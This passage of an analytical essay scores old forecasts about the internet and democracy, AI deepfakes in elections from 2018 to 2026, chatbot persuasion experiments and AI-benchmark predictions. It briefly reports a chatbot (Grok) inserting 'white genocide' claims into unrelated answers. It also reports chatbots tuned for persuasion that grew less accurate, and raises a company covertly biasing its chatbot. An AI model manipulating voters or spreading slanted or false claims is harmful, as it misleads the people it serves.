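| 5% of retail purchases online by the end of the decade | Dave Chalk, an industry commentator, 1995 | Wrong: about 1% in the United States in 2000, and 5% around 2012 |
| Living without the net in 2015 will be like living without electricity | Bob Smith, an engineer | Right in rich countries |
| Violent conflict between virtual and actual communities will be a permanent feature of life by 2015 | Smith | Too vague to judge |

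These are nearly all predictions about adoption. The collection has very few political ones. Only two entries are listed under "political activity", and one of those is from an unsigned newspaper editorial. Elsewhere in the collection, Barlow thought online censorship was technically impossible, and Negroponte did not believe there would be a "Bit Police". Two less famous people made more accurate predictions. David Hayes, an engineer at NASA, feared in 1994 that tools for blocking junk messages would end up censoring unpopular political views. Stewart Baker, the former top lawyer at the US National Security Agency, wrote in 1995 that foreign governments would look for ways to control the net once they understood its power.

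Baker differed from Barlow mainly in asking what governments would do next. Barlow and Negroponte described what the technology let individuals do and assumed that governments would stay as they were in 1995. Baker had worked for a government that was already trying to control encryption, so he had less reason to assume this.

### *The Sovereign Individual*

The most detailed forecast of the end of the nation-state was *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London. Others had made the forecast earlier, but this book gave a chain of reasons for it. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) records predictions from 1990 to 1995 of the death of taxes, political parties and big cities.

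Davidson and Rees-Mogg argued that states are large because violence is profitable on a large scale. A government can tax a factory because the owner cannot move it. They predicted that once people earned their living from information and kept their savings in encrypted money that no government could find, the most productive could leave whenever taxes rose. Governments would have to treat them as customers. The nation-state, in the book's words, "will starve to death as its tax revenues decline", and welfare payments would end with it.

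| Claim in *The Sovereign Individual* | Type | Position by the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption will allow private digital money that no government issues | Capability | Right: Bitcoin began in 2009 |
| People will use it instead of national currencies | Adoption | Wrong so far: most owners hold Bitcoin as an investment, and the digital coins that people use most for payments track the dollar |
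| Skilled people will be able to work for clients anywhere in the world | Capability | Right |
| Many will move to places with low taxes | Adoption | Mostly wrong: Americans do about a quarter of their paid work at home, but few people change country |
| Governments will cut taxes to compete | Political effect | Partly right: the average company tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% |
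| States will lose most of their revenue | Political effect | Wrong: tax revenue in OECD countries rose from about 33% of national income in 2000 to about 34% |
| Welfare states will collapse | Political effect | Wrong: public social spending in OECD countries rose from about 18% of national income to about 21% |
| People who lose out will turn to nationalism | Political effect | Right, though Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected them to fail |

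The book is known as prophetic, mainly because it predicted digital money, and the investor Peter Thiel wrote a preface for a new edition in 2020. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also correctly predicted the nationalist backlash, which Negroponte missed completely. But they expected digital money to help cause the state to collapse, which has not happened.

They wrongly assumed that because information could move freely, people would too. Programmers can work from anywhere, but most have homes and families, and employers who report their wages to the tax office. Computers have also helped tax collectors. Since 2017 more than a hundred governments have been automatically sending each other details of foreigners' bank accounts. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in 2023 that this had cut offshore tax evasion by about two-thirds. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment,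 which American investigators used to recover $3.6 billion of stolen coins in 2022.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave few dates and can fairly be read as describing a change that would take decades, but after nearly thirty years tax revenue should at least have started to fall. The EU Tax Observatory also found that billionaires pay very little tax relative to their wealth, which supports a narrower claim. But they mostly do this through holding companies, which depend on the laws of the states that the book expected to run short of revenue.

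### Kedzie's statistics

Most of these forecasters argued from general principles, but Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, used data. He published his first results in a conference paper (Kedzie 1995), and RAND published the full study, *Communication and Democracy*, in 1997. He hoped that a strong correlation between networks and democracy would offer "new policy options for promoting democracy worldwide". The blog post *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001) quotes this line with approval.

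Kedzie scored each country on its connections to the four main email networks of the time. For each network, a country got 0 if it had no connection and 1 to 4 according to how many connection points it had per person, so the total ran from 0 to 16. He compared these scores with the 1993–94 ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American research group. The email score predicted democracy better than income, schooling, life expectancy or ethnic make-up did. Each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher.

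Kedzie knew this could have other explanations. Democracies might adopt email faster, or wealth might lead to both. To test these possibilities, he used two-stage least squares, a method meant to separate cause from effect. He first predicted each country's email score from its literacy rate and number of telephone lines, then checked whether the predicted scores correlated with democracy. They did, while democracy had no significant effect on email.

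The method works only if literacy and telephones affect democracy solely through email, which can't be right. Hardly anyone had email in 1993, while literate people had been reading newspapers and opposition parties had been using telephones for decades. Income and the email score were also so closely correlated (0.84) that the statistics could hardly separate their effects. In one of his models, richer countries were significantly less democratic once he controlled for email. Most research finds the opposite, so this result should have been a warning.

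Kedzie's best argument was that the link between email and democracy was strongest in the former Communist countries and Africa, where politics was changing fast, and weakest in western Europe. If email simply followed democracy, he reasoned, he would have found the link mainly in old democracies. But the Communist governments of eastern Europe fell before most of their citizens had heard of email. Countries close to the West, such as the Czech Republic, then got elections and computer networks at about the same time.

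He predicted from these results that governments that suppressed the new technology to protect their power would sacrifice economic growth, the "dictator's dilemma" of his title. He also wanted the United States to support connections abroad because they might spread democracy, according to Elon University. China, Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies avoided the dilemma by encouraging commercial use and policing political use. China's economy has grown about fifteenfold in dollar terms since 2000.

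Later data allowed a better test, because researchers could follow countries over time. *A Time-Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Emerging Media Diffusion, 1994–2014* (Mays and Groshek, 2017) used at least forty years of democracy scores for each of 72 countries to forecast their scores for 2004 to 2014, with a margin of error. If the internet and mobile phones were spreading democracy, many countries' actual scores should have been above the forecast range. Four countries scored above it, 14 fell below it at some point, and the other 54 stayed within it. Groshek's earlier study of the same countries found three above the range for 1994 to 2003.

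The internet had little to do with most of the four successes. In Bhutan the king imposed democracy on a sometimes reluctant public when only about 6% of people were online. Nepal's change followed a civil war and the fall of its monarchy, and Myanmar's army gave up some of its power in 2011. Kyrgyzstan is the strongest evidence for the optimists' view. About 10% of its people were online in 2005, compared with 0.3% in neighbouring Tajikistan. Both countries held elections that year, but only in Kyrgyzstan did protesters drive out the president. One pair of countries can't show whether the internet made the difference. Kyrgyzstan has since become much more repressive, starting in 2020, and Myanmar's army took back full control in 2021.

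The 14 countries with scores below the forecast range are weaker evidence of a trend away from democracy than Mays and Groshek suggest. Mexico is one of the 14, but its score stayed level when it had been forecast to keep rising. Spain and Portugal are also on the list, although both had the highest possible score throughout, so their forecasts must have gone above the top of the scale. The study is good evidence that the internet had no large general effect in favour of democracy, but much weaker evidence on whether it did harm.

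### The dissenters

Some writers had doubted the optimists from the start. In 1999 Andrew Shapiro, an American lawyer and journalist, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the internet could suppress democracy as well as promote it, and that repressive governments might use it to gain power over their people. Karlin Lillington reread the article years later for The Irish Times' *The more the internet changes, the more it stays the same* and thought that much of it could have been newly written. Shapiro's business predictions were less accurate. He expected Microsoft, which had started selling travel and used cars online, to dominate the future, and he thought internet television was close.

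His political forecasts lasted better than his commercial ones partly because he worded them more cautiously. No outcome could have contradicted his claim that the internet "may suppress as well as promote democracy". But he also made the definite claim that governments could regulate the internet, which Barlow had denied, and he was right.

Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas made a riskier claim in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003). They studied China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma (Myanmar), the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and concluded that the internet did not necessarily threaten authoritarian rule and that some governments were using it to strengthen themselves. Freedom House rates none of the eight countries as free today. The book would have looked weaker in 2012, when Egypt had just elected a president and Myanmar was opening up, but the armies of both countries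 have since taken power again. A forecast of no political change, made in 2003 without considering the internet, would have been equally accurate for these eight countries.

The dissenters were better at explaining how governments would cope. Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that dictators would use the internet to watch their opponents and spread propaganda, and that most users would prefer entertainment to politics. All of this has since happened in China and Russia, and much of it was already happening when he wrote. These claims were more specific than the optimists', but they were about methods. None of the dissenters gave a probability that any particular government would survive, so we can't tell whether they would have beaten the no-change baseline.

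### The Arab uprisings

Morozov's book came out in January 2011, just as events seemed to contradict it. On 14 January the president of Tunisia fled after weeks of protests that people had filmed and shared on Facebook. Egyptians used a Facebook page to call a demonstration on 25 January, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later. *Communication Technology and Protest* notes that many commentators called these events Twitter or Facebook revolutions.

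Even then, some evidence did not fit. The Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days from 28 January, and the crowds grew. An influential article quoted by Mays and Groshek argued that the countries with the most dramatic protests were among the most connected in the region, which is true of Bahrain and Tunisia but not of Libya or Yemen.

| Country | Share of people online in 2010 | Position at the end of 2012 | Later |
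|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 37% | Elected assembly writing a constitution | President suspended parliament in 2021 and has since jailed many opponents |
| Egypt | About 22% | Elected president | Army removed him in 2013 |
| Syria | About 21% | Civil war | Rebel forces overthrew President Assad in December 2024 |
| Libya | 14% | Gaddafi overthrown with NATO's help; elected congress | Civil war and rival governments |
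| Yemen | 12% | President had stepped down | Civil war from 2014 |
| Bahrain | 55% | Royal family had crushed the protests | Royal family still rules |
| Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Nearly 70% | No uprising | Royal families still rule |

At the end of 2012, a reader could have cited several fallen dictators and three new elected bodies in support of Clinton's or Kedzie's predictions. In 2018, David Souter, a columnist for APC, an international network that campaigns on internet access and rights, found that only one of the countries, Tunisia, was recognisably freer. Tunisia has since lost most of those gains.

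The uprisings support a modest version of the forecast, in which the internet helps people start protests sooner and in larger numbers than the government expects. The optimists had predicted lasting democracy, which also depended on the army, foreign governments and whether the opposition could agree after the president left.

### Democracy since the internet spread

The world has not become much freer as internet use has spread, as it should have if the optimists had been right about the general effect. About 400 million people used the internet in 2000 and about six billion did in 2025. Freedom House found that 60 countries became less free in 2024 and 34 became freer. That was the nineteenth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains, and it found a twentieth in its 2026 report. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that uses different methods, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies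 at the end of 2024, and 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies.

Online freedom has also declined for fifteen consecutive years, according to a 2025 Freedom House report. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and improved in 17. Access Now, a campaign group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. These shutdowns are evidence against Barlow's claim that governments could not control the internet.

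These figures refute the forecast that the internet would make the world democratic, but they do not show that it made the world less so. By Freedom House's count, gains outnumbered losses for most of the period from 1989 to 2005, when the internet was also spreading quickly. The ratings also rest on experts' judgements. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little decline, and that experts may have become gloomier. Their argument weakens the case that democracy has collapsed worldwide, but it does not support predictions of a large improvement.

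### What the internet did to voters and protesters

Researchers can learn more by comparing places that got the internet at different times. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya matched the spread of fast mobile internet between 2008 and 2017 with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. They compared regions within the same country to set aside events that affected the whole country.

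"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" found that people approved less of their government after fast mobile internet arrived. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and was larger where the government censored newspapers and television. People with coverage were also more likely to notice real corruption scandals. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as coverage spread. Populist opposition parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not.

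*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, covered a wider body of research, 496 articles, and reached a similar conclusion. It linked digital media to more political participation and more exposure to information, which are probably good for democracy, and researchers often found these links in autocracies and new democracies. It also linked digital media to lower trust, more populism and more polarisation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How dangerous is digital media for democracy?*, those effects were clearer in established democracies in Europe and the United States.

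It is less certain how far the internet causes the harm. Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the review, said in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media causes increased polarisation in mature democracies. But many of the 496 articles report only correlations, and experiments have given mixed results. Americans whom researchers paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections became slightly less polarised on policy, but knew less about the news. In Bosnia, people who left Facebook for a week in 2019 thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. When researchers working with Meta gave some American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, they found no measurable change in polarisation.

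### Why the effects differed

The Bosnian result was strongest among people who rarely met other ethnic groups. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they came across them, whereas many Americans had other sources of news and company. The same reasoning helps explain why Guriev and colleagues found a larger effect where the government controlled the newspapers, since people with a free press had less to learn from the internet.

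Whether a change counts as good also depends on the country. Clinton hoped that the internet would make Chinese people more critical of their government, and Lewandowsky worries that it has made Americans and Europeans trust theirs less. These may be the same effect. A technology that helps people find fault with whoever is in power threatens dictators and makes things harder for elected governments, but dictators can censor it and elected governments mostly can't or won't. This may be why the internet has done more to make people critical of their governments in Europe, where the optimists had not thought this was needed, than in China.

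Protests and changes of government also need different things. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, during the protests over the 2011 parliamentary election. In cities where 10% more people used VK, about 19% more people protested. But VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have helped people who were already angry find each other, not persuaded anyone new. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements that can fill a square in a few days never have to build the organisation they will later need to negotiate or win elections.

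In Russia the government also had time to respond. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in May 2012, and the police arrested many of the protesters. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, left the company in 2014, saying that allies of the Kremlin had taken control of it.

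## AI and elections: predictions made from 2018 to 2024

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which machine learning had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. The word "deepfake" now means any realistic fake video, image or recording of a real person made with AI. Within months of the posts, while many people were still blaming social media for the 2016 election results, researchers and politicians were predicting how deepfakes would harm elections, and some said in which year.

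### Warnings from 2018 to 2020

In February 2018 the technologist Aviv Ovadya told BuzzFeed News that the world was heading for an "infocalypse", in which people would no longer agree on what was real or would give up trying to find out. He had warned about false news before the 2016 election, so journalists took him seriously. The same year, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that a well-timed deepfake could tip an election. They also predicted that once people knew recordings could be faked, politicians could dismiss real ones as fakes, an effect they called the "liar's dividend".

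None of these warnings had a deadline, but a bet that the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in June 2018 did. A group of AI researchers wagered cocktails on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. No such video appeared, so the sceptics won.

Adam Schiff, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, told social media companies in June 2019 to act before "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Texas and California passed laws against election deepfakes that year. No deepfake played a noticeable part in the 2020 campaign. The best-known doctored video of the period made the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi sound drunk by slowing down the footage. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use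 it to write false news. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

These forecasts may have been wrong only about the timing. Making a convincing deepfake still took skill and patience in 2020, but by 2024 anyone could clone a voice from a short recording.

### The forecasts for 2024

Predictions became more dramatic around the 2024 elections, which were held in countries with about half of the world's population. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

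The most quoted forecast came from the World Economic Forum. According to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks*, the forum's survey asked 1,490 experts how severe various risks would be over one, two and ten years. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first over two years. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) repeated the survey report's claim that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and named seven countries with elections due: Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

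The top-ranked risk covered false information of every kind. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate item, which came 29th over two years and sixth over ten. Many people thought the top risk was specifically about AI. CNBC Africa, for example, reported that "AI-derived misinformation" had come top. The forum encouraged the confusion by presenting generative AI as the reason the risk had grown. The experts ranked risks by severity, so the ranking doesn't give a probability that could be scored.

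Some researchers predicted the opposite. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution is the hard part. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study the news media, were also sceptical that year. None of the four gave a probability, but all of them published their views before the elections.

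| Forecast | Type | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fakes will become cheap and easy to make (several people, 2018) | Capability | None | Right |
| A deepfake of a candidate will get two million views before anyone debunks it (one side of the bet, 2018) | Adoption | End of 2018 | Wrong |
| Viral deepfakes will pollute the US election unless companies act (Schiff, 2019) | Adoption and political effect | November 2020 | Wrong, though companies did adopt some rules |
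| A tsunami of misinformation (Etzioni, 2023) | Adoption | 2024 | Wrong for AI fakes, by the published counts |
| Misinformation may radically disrupt several countries' elections (World Economic Forum, 2024) | Political effect | January 2026 | One clear case, Romania |
| People will stop agreeing on what is real (Ovadya, 2018) | Political effect | None | Too vague to judge |

### What researchers counted in 2024

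Kapoor and Narayanan tested their own forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For each case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world, they asked whether someone had meant to deceive and what it would have cost to make similar content without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use in elections that they reviewed. In California, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than to mislead. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that Photoshop experts, video editors or actors could have produced similar content without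 AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed deepfake was actually a video of a hired actor.

Cheap fakes, made with ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context, were far more common than AI-generated fakes. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of them in the United States, and in Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common.

The cost estimates are less convincing than the counts because they show only that each fake was cheap to copy by hand, while the warnings were mostly about people producing thousands of different fakes at once. A database of cases that journalists noticed is also likely to miss campaigns made up of many small fakes.

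The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored the same elections independently, mostly through news reports and other public sources.

| Source | Elections | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WIRED*, analysed by Kapoor and Narayanan | Worldwide, 2024 | Uses of AI | 78, half of them deceptive |
| German Marshall Fund | Worldwide, from September 2023 | Deepfakes | 133 |
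| Alan Turing Institute | 112 national elections, January 2023 to May 2024 | Elections with signs of AI interference | 19 |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK, July 2024 | Viral AI fakes | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | European Parliament and France, June and July 2024 | Viral AI fakes | 11 |

TechInformed reported the count of 19 elections, and IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* reported the British figure. The institute described the volume in the United States as "far higher" than elsewhere but "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

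Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He explained that there were few AI fakes compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who saw the fakes often already agreed with them. Carr and Köhler reached a similar conclusion in *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024), written for the Munich Security Conference.

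Some of the attempts were clumsy. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* describes Russian-linked operators who used chatbots to rewrite real news stories but left their instructions to the chatbot in many of the published articles. Most of the misleading AI content that went viral in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking.

The most famous American case was a robocall in January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Biden won the primary easily. The political consultant who paid for the call said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. He was facing a $6 million fine. Nobody repeated the trick on that scale during the campaign.

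Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023 was probably the closest a deepfake came to deciding a result. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost by about five points after some polls had shown it level or ahead. But exit polls also put his party ahead, and the recording can't explain that error because exit polls ask people how they have just voted. The pre-election polls may have been wrong in the same way.

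False information made without AI had clearer effects. In the weeks before the American election, the best-known false stories were about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes, and AI drove neither. Less than a month after Britain's general election, social media posts using an invented name falsely claimed that the man who had killed three girls in Southport was an asylum seeker, which helped to set off a week of riots. The riots support the World Economic Forum's warning that misinformation could cause unrest, but the false claim did not depend on AI.

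### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. The president then declassified intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. About 25,000 accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

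The court objected to the campaign's undeclared funding and its non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". But the intelligence reports were mainly about paid influencers, coordinated accounts and TikTok's promotion of Georgescu's videos without treating them as political content. Deepfakes and AI-written text were not central to the case. TikTok does use machine learning to choose what people see, but it did so long before 2024, and that was not what the forecasters were worried about. Romania is therefore weaker evidence for the 2024 forecasts than the court's wording suggests.

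It also isn't clear who was responsible. The reports suggested that Russia was, but the Romanian news site Snoop later found that a mainstream party, the National Liberals, had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. Nor is it known how many votes the campaign changed. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, and another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Some people may have voted for Simion out of anger at the annulment, but his result suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist candidate anyway.

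The World Economic Forum's forecast was partly right about Romania, since it covered misinformation from any source. But it referred to several countries, and Romania wasn't among the seven it named. Events in Romania came close, at best, to what the forecasts about AI fakes predicted.

### Chatbots that persuade

Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay argue that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any technology. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and the effects were tiny.

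Two large studies published in December 2025 are the best evidence against this view. Both tested conversations with a chatbot, which can answer a voter's specific objections, rather than adverts or fake videos.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments they ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and asked them before and after how they felt about the candidates. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 AI models.

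| Experiment | People it tried to persuade | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Harris chatbot, US, 2024 | Likely Trump voters | 3.9 points |
| Pro-Trump chatbot, US, 2024 | Likely Harris voters | 1.5 points |
| Chatbots for either side, Canada and Poland, 2025 | Supporters of the other side | About 10 points |
| Chatbot tuned to be as persuasive as possible, UK | Everyone | 15.9 points |
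| The same chatbot | People who disagreed at the start | 26.1 points |

Among Americans, the shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of the video adverts researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift was smallest in the United States, where voters had the most settled views of the candidates, which fits earlier research on advertising.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering many facts and arguments. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot became much less persuasive when told not to use facts. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many forecasters had feared most, added less than half a point on average in the British experiments. Some of the chatbots' claims were false, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

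The results are hard to apply to real elections. Participants were paid, and most voters would not choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot arguing for the other side. A four-point shift on a scale also does not necessarily change a person's vote. The effects faded too, with roughly 40% of the shift in the British study remaining after a month.

The number of votes a chatbot could change depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. In 2024 Donald Trump won Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes, so the result would have changed if about 60,000 of his 3.5 million voters there had switched to his opponent. Suppose a rival campaign had persuaded 2% of his voters to talk to a chatbot, and one in 25 of them had switched, for a total of about 2,800 votes. If all of his voters had talked to it, about 140,000 would have switched at the same rate.

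Campaigns have no obvious way to reach that many people. Simon and Altay quote research from 2025 that found chatbots could match human persuaders under ideal conditions, but that traditional methods were "much easier to scale". The problem would be different if voters were already consulting chatbots for other reasons. In a survey across several countries, 7% of people said they used generative AI for political news and information, but Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about something relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

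A company that wanted to influence an election could therefore adjust its own chatbot. Simon and Altay accept that this is possible but think people would notice all but the subtlest attempts. People did notice in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. That was a crude example, though, and a slight bias in how a chatbot describes two candidates would be much harder to spot.

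### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 adverts made at least partly with AI, with spending of about $20 million. Its September report, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), raised the count to 164. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) lists 220 adverts by October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the election, which was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

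The adoption forecasts were therefore eventually right, at least for advertising. The growth is probably less dramatic than it looks, because a 3,000-fold increase to $187 million implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such adverts in 2024. The 2024 figure must depend partly on what the trackers could recognise. The $187 million is also under 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the research firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the midterms.

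In the September count, 69% of the adverts carried no notice that AI had been used, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. By October, the share without a notice was above 70%, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). No federal law requires a notice, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing notices. An advert without a notice isn't necessarily deceptive, since the count includes adverts that used AI only to enhance ordinary pictures.

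Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts in the final count, and Republicans did badly in the elections. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

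The results show that outspending opponents on AI adverts doesn't guarantee victory, but the adverts may still have had an effect. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they angered people into supporting him. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the adverts, and the Wesleyan count covers spending and disclosure, not votes.

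### Why "not found" is weaker than "absent"

The same problem affects the studies of 2024. Suppose a deepfake reaches one voter in ten and changes the vote of one in fifty of those who see it. It moves 0.2% of all voters from one candidate to the other, which changes the gap between them by 0.4 points. That would be enough to decide a very close election, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so the effect would not show up. Even if researchers could choose at random who saw the deepfake, they would need about 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of one vote in fifty.

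Large effects are easier to rule out. To win the presidency in 2024, Kamala Harris would have needed Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and she lost Pennsylvania by 1.7 points. To decide the election, an AI campaign would have had to be several times as effective as the invented deepfake in all three states, without researchers or journalists noticing anything on that scale. The forecasts of a tsunami or an Armageddon were about effects at least that large, so there is good evidence against them, but only weak evidence against a small effect in some close local race.

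Researchers also count only the fakes that somebody recognises. A cloned voice of a president is easy to investigate, but a chatbot's comment posted from a fake account, or a message in a private WhatsApp group, may look like any other. The Wesleyan Media Project calls its own count "undoubtedly an underestimate". Methods of interference also change. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts in the 2025 elections to reduce turnout and to plant false material where chatbots would repeat it to voters.

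The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. In 2024 American regulators confirmed within weeks of the Biden robocall that existing law banned AI voices in such calls, and 20 technology companies promised to act against election deepfakes. There is some evidence that legal and reputational risks influenced people who make such content. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) interviewed influencers, political consultants and other creators, and found that they mostly made their use of AI obvious or promotional to reduce those risks. But cheap fakes were still plentiful in 2024, so these risks can explain why there were few deceptive deepfakes but not why so little false content of any kind seems to have changed votes.

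Some of the harm was to people rather than to election results. Stockwell reports that deepfake pornography targeted several female politicians in Britain, which may discourage women from standing for office. Suspicion of AI harmed another British candidate. His profile picture looked as if AI had edited it, so false rumours spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse.

Evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by calling a true scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. Ovadya's broader prediction that people would stop agreeing on what is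 real is harder to test. Trust in the news was already falling in many countries before deepfakes existed, so a further fall would not show that deepfakes caused it.

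## AI forecasts that have come due, 2021 to 2026

Hardly any of the people who warned about AI in elections gave probabilities. Over the same years, other forecasters gave probabilities or dates for how fast AI would improve, how many people would use it and what governments would do about it. Enough of these forecasts have come due to compare how accurate the three types were.

### The 2022 tournament

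From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They were superforecasters and experts on particular threats, and they made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics while trying to change each other's minds. The organiser was the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

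Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
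| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, although the experts thought the outcome nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The logarithmic rule that Tetlock and colleagues suggest for unlikely events separates the groups more clearly, with penalties of about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

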